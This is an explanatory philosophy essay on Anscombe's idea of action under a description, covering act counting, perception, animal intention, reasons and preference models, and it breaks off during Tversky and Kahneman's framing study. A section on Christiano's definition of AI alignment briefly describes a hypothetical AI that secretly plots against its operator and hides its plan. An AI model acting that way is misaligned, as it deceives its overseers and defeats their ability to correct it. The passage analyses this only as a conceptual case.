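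Other critics objected that animals have intentions but no language. Anscombe answers with the example of a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed, where somebody has smeared the twig with sticky birdlime. The bird meant to land on the twig but not on birdlime, though there was only one landing. The bird can have this intention without having the descriptions we need to report it.

### The argument from timing

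In June 1968 Sirhan Sirhan shot Robert Kennedy, who died the following day. The shooting was over within seconds, so if it was the killing, the killing was also over while Kennedy was still alive. But nobody could truly have said that evening that Sirhan had killed him, so Thomson concluded that the killing was not the shooting.

Anscombe agrees that before Kennedy died it was too early to say "Sirhan has killed Kennedy", but denies that this shows there were two acts. A man becomes a grandfather when his first grandchild is born, but he is still the same man. In the same way, the shooting had already happened and only later came to be a killing. Thomson says that Kennedy had to die for the killing to have taken place, whereas Anscombe says his death was needed only to make the shooting a killing.

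Goldman has another argument, the only one of his that Anscombe does not dismiss as merely frivolous. John pulls a trigger, the gun goes off, and Jim dies. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, but it sounds bizarre to say that killing Jim did, so Goldman concludes that killing Jim was a different act. Anscombe replies that the sentence is true, but sounds odd because it describes the act in terms of something that had not yet happened, as "he married his widow" does. The oddness disappears if we say that the act which turned out to be the killing of Jim caused the gun to go off.

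Davidson changed his mind about the timing. In 1969 he discussed a man who poisons the water tank of a spaceship before it leaves Earth. The traveller drinks the water on Mars and dies. Davidson accepted that the poisoner had killed the traveller long before the traveller died, and tried to explain why this sounds false. By 1985 he preferred a different answer. In his example, a man called Arthur plants a time bomb on an aeroplane. "Arthur destroyed the aeroplane" means that Arthur did something and that this caused the aeroplane's destruction. The sentence therefore involves two events, and "When did he destroy it?" has no single answer. Only the first event was Arthur's act, and it was over once he had planted the bomb.

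On the view that lesser acts are parts of larger ones, the killing starts with the shot and ends with the death. This avoids saying that the killing is over before the victim dies, but it means the killing can continue while the killer is asleep or even dead. Davidson asks what a queen who has poured poison into the king's ear still has to do to kill him, and the answer seems to be nothing.

Davidson describes a court case that raised a similar question. During a fight on an Irish ship, a man named Humphries went overboard and was lost. A court in Ireland convicted a man named Thomas of manslaughter. His lawyer appealed, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction because the death was an ingredient of the crime and had not happened on board. The appeal failed. Davidson thinks the court was right, because an act has to cause a death to be manslaughter, but the death is not part of the act.

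The unifiers seem to have the stronger argument about timing. They must accept some strange sentences, but they can explain why these sound strange, and their opponents must accept strange sentences too. Thomson herself eventually said that the question of exactly when the killing happened has no true answer.

### What the count leaves open

No general rule for counting acts seems likely to end the dispute. Davidson once proposed that events are identical if they have exactly the same causes and effects, but he later agreed with the philosopher W. V. Quine that this test was circular. Anscombe adds that the test would not have settled the dispute with Goldman anyway, because he would deny that the acts have the same causes and effects. She thinks no such rule exists. We can count kisses and explosions, but "How many actions did you do this morning?" has no more of an answer than "How many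 things are there in the room?"

The number of acts can seem to matter in law. Pfeifer quotes Monroe Beardsley's example of a woman in New Jersey who shot her boyfriend outside a bar. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two weapons charges could be distinct crimes if they were not distinct acts. A unifier can answer that the law may attach a penalty to each of two descriptions of the same act. Whether it should is a question about fair punishment, which a multiplier also has to answer.

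However we count the acts of the man at the switch, we also have to explain why he turned on the light intentionally but did not intentionally alert the prowler. If he performed one act, it was intentional under "turning on the light" and not under "alerting a prowler". If he performed four, turning on the light was an intentional one and alerting the prowler was not. If the lesser acts are parts of a larger one, the larger act was unintentional even though it had an intentional part. His ignorance of the prowler is enough to explain the difference. But he knew that the light would use electricity, and we cannot tell by counting his acts whether he used it intentionally.

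## What an agent sees and what it aims at

The man at the switch alerts a prowler he hasn't seen, but an agent can also fail to recognize someone he does see. In "The Intentionality of Sensation", the 1965 paper that contains the conversation about Smith's pen, Anscombe describes a man who looks straight at his father, takes him for a stag and shoots him. She uses the case to argue that seeing and aiming depend on descriptions in much the same way as intending does.

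### Three marks of intention

Each example illustrates a mark of intention. The pen shows that not every true description of an act describes what the agent intends. The book put down on the table shows that the intended description can be indeterminate, and the slip of the tongue shows that it can fit nothing he does.

Seeing has the same three marks. In *Sensation and the Grammar of Life*, Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman (2020) give the example of someone who sees a man in a red coat and is surprised to hear that he is the mayor. "The mayor" is a true description of him, but she did not see him under that description. What a person sees can also be indeterminate. Anscombe contrasts seeing six buttons on a coat with seeing a lot of snowflakes through a window, but no definite number of them. Finally, what a person sees may not exist. Someone who screws up his eyes at a lamp sees rays shooting out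 of it, although there may be no rays there.

Anscombe thinks the three marks are connected. A person can think of a man without thinking of a man of any particular height, but he can't hit a man of no particular height, because there are no such men. Since a thought can leave so much out, a real man will always have true descriptions under which nobody is thinking of him.

Many verbs, like "think of", can take an object that does not exist. "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true even though Zeus does not exist, whereas a dog can bite a postman only if there is a postman to bite. Anscombe argues that the Greeks did not worship their idea of Zeus, even though that idea existed, just as someone who thinks of Winston Churchill is not thinking of an idea of Churchill.

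Anscombe calls what the Greeks worshipped an *intentional object*, using "object" as in "object of desire" and not as in "the objects found in the accused man's pockets". She compares it to the direct object in a grammar lesson. A teacher writes "John sent Mary a book" and asks what the sentence says John sent. The right answer is "a book", but a pupil who asks "Which book?" has misunderstood, because the teacher made the sentence up. So the direct object isn't an actual book, and it isn't a pair of words either, since the sentence doesn't say that John sent Mary words. Anscombe concludes that it is a mistake to ask what kind of thing a direct object is, and that the same is true of intentional objects.

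### The hunter and the stag

A witness to the shooting might say, "He aimed at his father," which is true in one sense and false in another. The hunter was aiming at a stag, so "a stag" gives the intentional object of his aim, even though there was no stag.

To find the sense in which the witness is right, Anscombe asks what the hunter was aiming at *in* aiming at a stag. The answer might be "that dark patch against the foliage". This phrase also gives an intentional object, because it describes the target as the hunter saw it. Unlike "a stag", it describes something that was really there. The dark patch was his father's hat, with his father's head in it, so his father was what Anscombe calls the *material object* of his aim.

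A material object in this sense need not be physical. If someone owes five dollars and thinks about the debt, the debt is the material object of the thought. People may also reject a description of the material object of their own thought or worship. Worshippers of a wooden idol, for example, would not agree that they worship a mere hunk of wood.

The father would still have been the material object of the hunter's aim if the shot had missed. But if the hunter had hallucinated the whole scene, fired at a patch in it and happened to hit his father, he would not have been aiming at his father.

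The hunter aims at the dark patch, and if it moves left, he will swing the barrel left. But a dark patch is no reason to shoot. He fires because he takes it for a stag. If a friend whispered that it was only a bush, he would lower the gun, though the patch might look exactly as it did before. As Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman point out, the false description "stag" explains why he took the shot. A complete list of the true descriptions of his target would leave out his reason for firing.

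### Two theories of seeing

Anscombe wrote the paper against two theories. According to the sense-data theory, which she traces to George Berkeley in the eighteenth century and Bertrand Russell in the twentieth, people are immediately aware only of impressions, such as patches of colour. "Ordinary language" philosophers replied that people see the things around them directly. They usually added that nobody can see what isn't there, just as nobody can hit what isn't there, and that a person can only think he sees it.

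Anscombe's example against the second theory is a test for a squint. The oculist shows the patient a bird on one card and a nest on another, and tells him to move handles until he sees the bird in the nest. The bird is never in the nest, but the oculist does not first have to teach him a new meaning of "see".

She accepts much of what the ordinary-language philosophers say. She agrees that "You can't have seen a lion, there wasn't any lion there" is a normal remark, and that words for colours and shapes apply first of all to things. A bright red toy elephant may look greyish-brown in a certain light, but to understand this we need to know what it is for something to *be* greyish-brown.

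More recently, the philosopher Charles Travis has objected that "see" is a success verb, so a man who hallucinates lions in his kitchen is not seeing anything. Mac Cumhaill and Wiseman answer that the success use is the normal one and the one children learn first, but that people later learn others. For example, a patient having an eye test may say that he sees a red line to the left of a green one, and the doctor does not correct him even if the green line is really on the left.

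Even if Travis is right about the word, his point matters little for explaining why the hunter fired. "It looked to him like a stag" can be true when there is no stag, and it helps explain the shot just as well.

Anscombe thinks the sense-data theorists start from something true. Whenever someone is seeing, there is always an answer to the question of what he sees. We may call whatever he sees "the visual impression", just as we may call whatever John sent Mary "the direct object". The theorists go wrong when they conclude that people see impressions, which is like concluding that John sent Mary a direct object.

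Berkeley and Russell also held that we see only an arrangement of coloured patches, and infer or construct everything else. Anscombe answers that she once opened her eyes and saw something black and rectangular standing on end. She took it to be three or four feet away, and it looked several feet high. If anything it looked like a thick post, but she knew there was no such thing in her bedroom. It was the striking surface of a matchbox a few inches from her eye. The size and distance were part of how it looked, since she had no idea what the object was and so could not have worked out its size from that.

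A defender of sense-data could reply that impressions include size and distance as well as colour. This would answer the matchbox example, but not the objection that people don't see impressions at all.

### The stimulus, the appearance and what the agent makes of it

The *stimulus* is the light or sound that reaches a person's senses from a thing. People easily confuse it with how the thing looks or sounds, and confuse either of these with what the person takes the thing to be. Three of Anscombe's examples, the last borrowed from William James, show the differences.

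| Example | Stimulus | How it looks or sounds | What the person takes it to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hunter | Light from a hat and the leaves around it | A dark patch against the foliage | A stag |
| The matchbox | Light from a small surface a few inches away | Something black, upright and several feet high | Something a few feet away, but she can't think what |
| The snoring dog | The snores of a little dog close by | A tremendous roar outside | For a moment, a great machine or a flood |

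Any of the three can change without the others. If the hunter had known that his father was out walking in a dark hat, the patch might have looked the same, but he would have taken it for his father. If Anscombe had seen the matchbox at its true distance, much the same light would have reached her eye, but the matchbox would have looked small.

We therefore cannot tell what the agent is acting on from a description of the stimulus. Anscombe remarks that what happens optically in a man's eye does not show him anything. Light of certain wavelengths reaches the hunter's eye, but he doesn't see wavelengths. His brain may well calculate distances from that light, but he doesn't do the calculation himself and couldn't mention it if someone asked why he fired.

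People also confuse how a thing looks with what they believe about it. Anscombe tells a story about the philosopher Frank Cioffi, who brought a stick in a glass of water to a discussion. He asked an ordinary-language philosopher whether he meant to say that the stick did not look bent. The man replied that it looked like a straight stick in water, but when Cioffi took it out, it was in fact bent.

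The cause of an experience also doesn't settle which thing a person sees. Suppose Anscombe, with poor eyesight, sees only a shiny blur over there, and the blur is her watch. The watch isn't a blur, but it is shiny and over there, so she is seeing her watch. If the watch somehow caused her to see a red triangular blur *here*, she thinks it would be wrong to say that she was seeing the watch. Similarly, a patient who complains of specks before his eyes may really be seeing debris that floats in the fluid of the eye. If the debris made him see a little red devil, he would not be seeing the debris. In these cases, a person sees the thing that causes the experience only if some of their description of what they see is also true of that thing.

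### Whether animals act under descriptions

Anscombe's example of the bird on the limed twig suggested that an animal can intend an act under one description and not another. The hunter can tell us that he was shooting at a stag, but a cat can't tell us that it is stalking a bird, so the cat helps to show how we find the description when the agent can't give it.

In *Intention*, Anscombe writes that "volition and sense-knowledge cannot be described independently of one another". When we ask why a cat is crouching and slinking along, the natural answer, in her words, is "It's stalking that bird; see, its eye is fixed on it." We describe a wider action that the cat is performing in crouching, as we do with the man at the pump. To describe it, we rely on what the cat perceives and on what it does if it catches the bird.

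The distinction between intentional and material objects applies here too. If the bird is a painted wooden ornament, the cat is stalking a piece of wood, but not under that description. The cat need not have our concept of a bird as an animal with feathers and an evolutionary history, and its aim may be no more definite than "something to catch".

Anscombe's teacher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a cat's stalking the "natural expression" of an intention. Anscombe disagreed, for reasons Richter (2020) discusses in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*. She thought that animals have intentions but cannot express them, and that we might as well call a car's stalling an expression of its being about to stop. A person who says "I'm going to catch the 9:15" makes a claim, and he may be lying or may fail to do what he says. A stalking cat is carrying out its intention and makes no claim about it that could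 be true or false.

If the cat can't correct us, our choice of description might seem arbitrary. Richter discusses a paper in which Richard Moran and Martin Stone say that *we* supply the description under which an animal's act is intentional. Martin Gustafsson objects that, on this view, animal intentions would be "just a piece of anthropomorphic fiction". He proposes choosing the description by what is good for the species. Pecking at seed is good for birds of that sort and getting stuck in birdlime isn't, so the bird meant to do only the first.

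Richter answers that a dog may plainly be trying to eat chocolate, even though chocolate can poison it, and that an onlooker can see a bird going for seed without knowing its species. He thinks we should first look at what the animal does. That seems right, though one observation may not be enough. A dog that eats chocolate might be after chocolate in particular or anything sweet, and we would have to offer it something else to find out.

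It is harder to say whether the cat acts for a *reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, going back at least to Plato and Aristotle, that treats human actions such as knitting a sweater as exercises of reason, unlike anything other animals do. In *Anscombe and the Difference Rationality Makes*, Marcus quotes Matthew Boyle, a recent member of this tradition, as writing that "we are the only creatures that act intentionally". Boyle thinks such action requires a power to determine which ends are worth pursuing.

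Marcus accepts that only rational creatures have this power, but argues that cats act intentionally and even know what they are doing. The heart's right ventricle pumps blood into an artery to get it to the lungs, but nobody thinks it intends to, because perception does not guide it. A cat stalking a bird, by contrast, slinks when it could scramble and keeps out of the bird's line of sight. It does these things because it is stalking the bird, so Marcus concludes that it must know it is stalking.

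The last step is open to doubt. The cat has to keep track of the bird, and its goal has to control how it moves, but it isn't obvious that the cat must also know something about itself. Anscombe's claim is more modest. In a passage Richter quotes, she says that someone can call the bird's act intentional under one description and not another without taking a position on whether birds have beliefs.

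Marcus is more persuasive about what animals lack. A person can decide today to catch a mouse next week, then do nothing about it and hardly think of it until then. A cat's aim exists only in what the cat is doing, though that can include lying in wait or struggling against a leash. If this is right, a cat can act under a description, but it can't decide now to do something later.

### Hacking on available descriptions

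The philosopher Ian Hacking used Anscombe's work to argue that what people can intend depends on language. As Cooper (2004) sets out the argument in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, intentional actions are actions under a description, and our intentional actions make us the kinds of people we are. New descriptions therefore make new intentional actions possible, and with them new kinds of people. Hacking (2007), in *Kinds of People*, uses the term "making up people" for cases where a new scientific classification creates a new way to be a person.

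The student essay *Hacking and Human Kinds* recounts Hacking's example of the French café waiter whom Jean-Paul Sartre describes as trying hard to be a café waiter. A few hundred years earlier, nobody in France could have tried to be one.

Cooper objects that Hacking takes the phrase "under a description" too literally. Anscombe used it to mean only what older philosophers meant by *qua*, and one can intend an act *qua* something that nobody has words for. Cooper imagines Ug, a caveman living before language, who is banging flints together. On Hacking's view, Ug can't intentionally light a fire, or even go outside. But surely he can bang the flints as a way of making a fire and not as a way of making a noise. Other people could find out which he was doing from how he reacts to them. If he wants a fire, he will probably smile when somebody brings wood, and if he is making music, he would prefer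 that they sing.

Cooper had attacked Hacking's claim that kinds of people differ fundamentally from natural kinds, such as gold or tigers. Hacking replied briefly in 2007 that neither class is clear enough for anyone to say whether they differ. His reply does not help with the case of Ug, who can intend to light a fire whether or not there are natural kinds.

Cooper grants that some acts need descriptions. Nobody can marry or make a promise without the right words, or at least without a practice in which such words count. Other acts depend on descriptions only in practice. Without a tradition of limericks, it might never occur to anyone to write one, but it would still be possible. The café waiter's case seems closer to marriage than to the limerick. Someone in 1600 could have intentionally carried drinks to tables for money, but he couldn't have been a café waiter, because he lacked not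 only the phrase but also a café to work in.

Allen (2018), in *Kinds behaving badly*, defends a weaker version of Hacking's claim, in which intentional action requires *classification* but not necessarily language. Ug must be able to tell making music from making a fire, and to notice when he has failed. If he accidentally sets light to the bearskin he is sitting on, that must count as a failure for him as well as for an onlooker. Otherwise we are only interpreting his behaviour, as we might interpret the behaviour of a snail or a faulty computer network. A cat could meet this standard if it sits by a mouse's hole to eat and not to block the doorway.

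This seems a better requirement than Hacking's, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because if Ug can sort outcomes for himself, he does not need his society to supply the categories. Hacking's claim holds up best for acts that are about a public classification. Cooper describes how, after people with multiple personality disorder appeared on American chat shows, some with animal personalities, more patients developed similar symptoms, and some barked. She treats this as ideas causing behaviour that was possible all along, which is fair for the barking. But Allen points out that people can also fake the features of a category. Pretending to have the disorder, unlike barking, requires some idea that the condition exists.

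## How reasons and preferences depend on descriptions

Cooper's caveman Ug bangs his flints together because he wants a fire. That isn't his reason for making a noise, even though banging the flints and making a noise are the same action. His desire for a fire explains the action only when we describe the action in certain ways. Davidson's 1963 account of reasons includes this point, and some theories of preference now include something similar.

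### Primary reasons

Davidson thought that a reason explains an act by showing something about it that appealed to the agent. For example, saying that buying a boat appealed to a man doesn't explain why he bought it unless we also say what appealed to him about it. Davidson calls the full explanation a *primary reason*. It consists of the agent's favourable attitude (a "pro attitude") towards acts with a certain property and his belief that this act, under a given description, has that property.

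Favourable attitudes include wants, passing urges, moral views and a sense of duty. An agent can have a favourable attitude towards an act without thinking it worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who wants all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes, even when he gives in, that it would be a good idea.

The man who alerted the prowler wanted to turn on the light and believed that flipping the switch would do it. It is therefore true that he flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. The same act alerted the prowler, but it is false that he alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light. If a reason explained an act under every description, the false statement would follow from the true one. Davidson's definition avoids this by tying a reason to an act under a particular description. The man did not think of his act as alerting a prowler, so no belief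 connected the act, under that description, with what he wanted.

An explanation can fail for reasons other than the man's ignorance of the prowler. Davidson adds that wanting to turn on the light does not explain why the man illuminated the room, even though he knew he was illuminating it. This explanation is backwards, since he turned on the light in order to illuminate the room. Davidson's definition does not exclude it, because the man may well believe that in illuminating the room he is turning on the light. But Davidson offers the definition only as a necessary condition, and Anscombe's order of "Why?" questions can supply what is missing.

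Davidson also held that the primary reason causes the act. This does not settle which description the reason fits, at least if he is right that there was only one act. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same event, so whatever caused one caused the other. Only the man's wants and beliefs can explain why his reason fits one description and not the other.

A want, like an intention, is less specific than any act that satisfies it. The man turned on the light at a particular moment and in a particular way, but indefinitely many other acts would have satisfied his want equally well.

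Even when we know what someone intends, we may not know his whole reason. If James goes to church to please his mother, he must favour pleasing her in some way, but he may enjoy pleasing her or merely think it his duty. Which attitude he has would affect whether he kept going if he stopped enjoying pleasing her.

The belief that forms part of a primary reason can be false. If I step on your toes because I think you stepped on mine, my belief explains what I did even if it is false. If you did step on my toes but I never noticed, that fact doesn't explain why I stepped on yours.

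### The gin and the petrol

A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes that the stuff in a bottle is gin, but it is petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it? Bernard Williams asks this in *Internal and external reasons*, first published in 1979, and finds that we are inclined to give two answers.

It seems natural to say that the man has no reason to drink the stuff, although he thinks he has. But if he drinks it, we can explain why just as we would if it had been gin, by saying that he wanted gin and thought this was gin. Williams points out that the explanation has the same form whether or not the belief is true.

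He denies that the man has a reason, because he thinks that when we describe an agent's reasons, we should be saying what it would be rational for the agent to do as well as explaining what he does. On his view, a desire gives someone no reason to act if the desire depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong that the act would help to satisfy it. The man is still acting rationally relative to his false belief.

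We can therefore distinguish the reason the man acts on from the reason there is for him to act. He acts on the reason that he would be drinking gin, but there is no such reason, because the bottle contains petrol. The reason he acts on depends on how he describes the drink to himself, so we cannot replace "gin" with "the stuff in the bottle" or "petrol" when we report it. Whether there is a reason for him to drink depends on what the drink is. If there is no reason for him to drink the petrol, there is no reason for him to drink the stuff in the bottle, whatever he calls it.

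A person can also have a reason he does not know about. Suppose the man is looking for gin, and somebody has poured some into a vinegar bottle on the shelf in front of him. He has a reason to open that bottle, though he would not give it if asked what he was doing. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to bear closely on what the man is doing. Otherwise we would say only that he *would* have a reason if he knew.

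Williams's paper is better known for its argument about whether a person can have a reason to do something that none of his motives could lead him to do. Finlay (2009) calls the paper one of the most influential in ethics and argues that philosophers have universally misunderstood its argument. The petrol case does not depend on the answer to that question, because the drinker has a suitable motive and is mistaken about what would satisfy it.

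### Wanting whatever someone else wants

Williams notices that we can describe the drinker's desire in two ways. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, the desire depends on his mistake, and he would lose it if he smelled the petrol. If he wants to drink gin, he would keep the desire and look for another bottle. The first desire is *de re* because it is about this particular stuff, and the second is *de dicto* because any gin would satisfy it.

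Paul Christiano used this distinction in 2018 to explain what he meant by calling an AI system aligned with its operator. He meant that the system is trying to do what the operator wants it to do, and he intended this *de dicto*. In his example, an AI thinks that its operator likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but the operator really prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though buying apples is not what the operator wants.

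The AI resembles the man with the petrol. Because it is mistaken about fruit, the kind of reason it thinks it has to buy apples does not exist, but the mistake does not change what it is trying to do. If it learned about the oranges, it would buy those instead, whereas an AI that simply aimed at buying apples would carry on buying apples.

Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI may still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, make a moral error, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano treats such failures as problems of knowledge or ability. He expects an aligned AI to try to find out what its operator prefers, for instance by asking whether the operator prefers apples or oranges if the choice matters enough to justify the interruption. He accepts that a broader definition is defensible, but thinks it would include many less urgent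 problems that probably need different techniques.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, objected that the narrow definition makes some urgent problems sound secondary, such as helping people understand their own values better and protecting those values from manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano replied that he should not have used a definition to suggest which research matters most, but that these were still different problems and people should be able to discuss them separately.

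A harder objection is that it can be unclear whether an AI is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that is mistaken about its operator's taste in fruit is still trying to do so. But the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked about a system that infers a person's goals from their behaviour and gets them entirely wrong. We could say that it is trying to do what the person wants but is badly misinformed, or that it is pursuing something unrelated. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered that the system, as Kosoy described it, would not be aligned, and that most cases would be clear to someone who had all the facts. He accepted that some would remain ambiguous.

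Some cases seem clear. Christiano contrasts an AI that makes a moral error while trying to help with one that secretly plots against its operator. The second AI keeps its plan secret because it knows the operator would object, so it can't be trying to do what the operator wants. Systems that have no such knowledge to hide are harder to judge. For them, we need to know whether correcting the mistake would change what they do, as it would for the AI that bought apples.

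The phrase "what the operator wants" is unclear too. Wei Dai pointed out that operators can be wrong about their own values, so an AI that does what they want may do harm. Christiano answered that he meant "want" in an idealised sense that he could not define precisely. The petrol case shows why he needed an idealised sense. If the thirsty man asks a robot to pour him what is in the bottle, he wants the stuff in the bottle and he wants gin, and the robot cannot give him both. Under an idealised reading, the robot should look for gin. That reading is easy to apply here because the man would agree at once if he knew the facts, but it is harder to apply when the operator would disagree even after hearing them.

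### Where preferences come from

Someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea usually prefers it for a reason, such as its taste or the caffeine. Standard theories of rational choice take the preference as given and do not explain where it came from. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) offers a model in which people prefer an option because of some of its properties, and their preferences can change when they focus on different ones.

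The model starts with a set of options and a set of properties that each option either has or lacks. At any given time, the agent focuses on only some of these properties in forming preferences. These properties are *motivationally salient*, and together they form the set *M*. After an attack of gallstones, for example, a man may choose food by whether it is healthy and no longer care whether it tastes rich.

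The agent also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks combinations of properties. It might rank "healthy but not sweet" above "sweet but not healthy". Together with *M*, it determines what the agent prefers:

x is at least as good as y in state M ⇔ {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

The agent compares two options by listing the salient properties of each and seeing which list ranks higher. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), by the same authors, describes preferences as the result of an agent's motivating reasons and a weighing relation between combinations of those reasons.

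Changing *M* can reverse a choice even if the weighing relation stays the same. Suppose a café offers an oat cake that is healthy but not sweet, a chocolate cake that is sweet but not healthy, and a stale plain cake that is neither. (This example is adapted from the 2010 paper, which also includes a sweet and healthy cake.) The customer ranks being healthy first, being sweet second, and being neither last.

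| What is salient | Ranking of the cakes | What the customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Oat, then chocolate, then plain | Oat cake |
| Health only | Oat, then chocolate and plain equally | Oat cake |
| Sweetness only | Chocolate, then oat and plain equally | Chocolate cake |
| Neither | All equal | Any of them |

A customer who has just read an article about heart disease buys the oat cake. If the smell of chocolate later makes her stop thinking about the article, she buys the chocolate cake. She has learned nothing new about the cakes, and she still ranks health above sweetness whenever she considers both.

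The model might seem able to fit any behaviour at all, so it is useful to know what it rules out. Dietrich and List show that it amounts to two axioms:

1. If two options have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of them, the agent's preference between those two options does not change.

The café customer obeys both. When health becomes salient as well as sweetness, she still prefers the chocolate cake to the plain one, since neither is healthy, but her preference between the oat cake and the chocolate cake may change, because the oat cake is healthy.

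Their theorem also requires that, for any two sets of properties that could be salient for the agent, the set of properties common to both could be salient too. Under this condition, the agent's preferences satisfy the two axioms if and only if a single weighing relation produces all those preferences.

Preferences produced by a weighing relation satisfy the axioms, as is easy to check. To prove the converse, suppose that option x has the same salient properties in state M as option x′ has in state N, and that the same holds for y in M and y′ in N. We need to show that the agent ranks x against y in M exactly as she ranks x′ against y′ in N. The proof compares both rankings with her ranking in a third state, K, where the only salient properties are those salient in both M and N.

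Any salient property that x or y has in M is also in N, so it is in K. Moving from M to K therefore removes only properties that neither x nor y has, so by the second axiom the agent's preference between x and y stays the same. For the same reason, her preference between x′ and y′ is the same in N and K. In K, x and x′ have the same salient properties, and so do y and y′. By the first axiom, she is indifferent within each pair, so her preference between x and y in M must match her preference between x′ and y′ in N.

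Without the condition about common properties, the proof fails because K may not be a possible state. An agent could then prefer having some property to having none in one state, and have the opposite preference in another, without violating either axiom.

The same weighing relation can also produce different behaviour in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version Dietrich and List use, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player adds up the payoffs salient to her and prefers a larger total. If only her own payoff is salient, she does better by defecting whatever the other player does. If both players' payoffs are salient, she prefers to cooperate, since the total is then 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 3 rather than 2 if the other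 defects.

Dietrich and List doubt that economists can explain such changes in general as the effect of new information, because people switch back and forth, while information usually rules out possibilities permanently. A man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he expects that, once inside, he will want wine. He already knows what wine is like and will learn nothing new about it there.

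The agent may instead have fixed preferences between options *as she perceives them*. Someone who sees a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them until she notices a difference. Dietrich and List regard this as another interpretation of the same model. This interpretation is close to Anscombe's view of seeing and aiming, since the agent responds to things as she takes them to be.

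### Red cups and blue cups

To predict a choice from this model, we need to know which properties are salient. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, points out that we may not be able to infer these properties from choices. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, and the café happens to serve coffee in red cups and tea in blue ones. We would also predict your choice correctly if we assumed that the only salient property is the colour of the cup and that you rank red above blue, even though the colour is no part of your reason.

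We could test this by serving the coffee in a blue cup. If you still choose it, the colour of the cup was not what attracted you, provided the same properties are salient in both choices. In the model, salience can vary with the situation, so somebody could insist that colour was salient until the café changed the cups and that taste is salient now. This is far-fetched for coffee, but to exclude it we need an assumption about which situations make which properties salient. Dietrich and List accept that the model needs such assumptions to predict particular choices.

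When two properties belong to exactly the same options, not even changing the cups is possible without adding new options. Dietrich and List give the example of an election in which the candidates who are at least 50 years old are also the ones with at least 25 years of political experience. They treat these as two properties, because they have different descriptions. But a voter who cares about age and a voter who cares about experience could rank the candidates identically, and their votes would not tell us who was who. (The same problem arises when two possible goals of an AI system coincide throughout its training.)

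Schwarz considers defining the salient properties as those that are the agent's reasons for her preferences. This would exclude the colour of the cup, but then we could not also use salience to explain what a reason is. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for the claim that the model explains what reasons are than for using the model to predict choices.

Schwarz also argues that the model covers only one kind of reason. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it will rain whether or not you carry one, so the rain does not make one outcome better than the other. Carrying the umbrella is better because you stay warm and dry. Rain is a reason because it is evidence that the umbrella will get you something you care about. This distinction resembles the one between the two parts of Davidson's primary reason. You have a favourable attitude to staying dry, and the rain supports your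 belief that carrying an umbrella will keep you dry.

### Choosing between descriptions

In Dietrich and List's model, each option has a full set of properties, but the agent attends to only some of these properties. People often have to choose between options that nobody has specified so fully. For example, a politician who votes to raise the minimum wage to $15 is not voting on how many shops will close, though some number will.

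In Leonard Savage's classic theory of decision-making under uncertainty, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Two descriptions that correspond to the same function describe the same act, so the theory cannot represent a preference between them. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) object that people may not have these states and outcomes in mind, and propose that people choose between descriptions.

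In their theory, a basic act has the form *do(φ)*, where φ is a sentence, and performing it makes φ true. Raising the minimum wage to $15 is *do(the minimum wage is $15)*. Agents can also choose conditional acts, such as raising the wage if the economy is healthy and otherwise doing nothing.

Since φ could be true in many different states, the theory includes a *selection function*, which takes the present state of the world and the sentence φ and gives the closest state in which φ is true. Which state is closest depends on how the agent sees the world. Robert Stalnaker had used a selection function to explain sentences such as "If I had struck the match, it would have lit."

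Suppose two politicians both assign a value of 10 to a higher minimum wage with no shops closing, 6 to leaving things as they are, and 2 to a higher wage with many closures. The first thinks that in the state closest to the current one with a $15 wage, the shops stay open, so she compares 10 with 6 and votes for the increase. The second thinks that many shops close in that state, so he compares 2 with 6 and votes against. They have the same values but vote differently because they fill in the details of the proposal differently.

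In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) extend the theory to plans with several steps, such as ringing a doorbell and then ringing again if nobody answers. They prove that if an agent's preferences between such plans are complete and transitive and satisfy one further axiom, we can represent her as maximising expected utility. The proof uses her preferences to construct her probabilities, utilities and selection function, as well as the states and outcomes, which Savage's theory assumes from the start.

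In the 2021 paper, Bjorndahl and Halpern say that their framework allows someone to react differently to a promise that all citizens will earn at least $15 an hour and a rule that all employers must pay at least that much, even though the two policies are equivalent. But the extra axiom in the 2023 paper implies that agents treat logically equivalent descriptions alike.

The two claims are compatible if the agent's language contains the wage policies as separate, logically unconnected sentences. We know that the policies are equivalent, but she cannot deduce this from the sentences by logic alone. She cannot, however, prefer "higher wages and lower taxes" to "lower taxes and higher wages", because those are logically equivalent. The theory can therefore describe people who do not see that two descriptions match, but not people who fail at simple logic.

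### Is it irrational to care about the description?

A *framing effect* is what psychologists call it when people's choices vary with the wording of the options. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known example in 1981, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between programmes described by how many people would be saved, and another between programmes described by how many would die.

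| Group | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Told how many would be saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | A one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will (28%) |
| Told how many would die | 400 people will die (22%) | A one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will (78%) |

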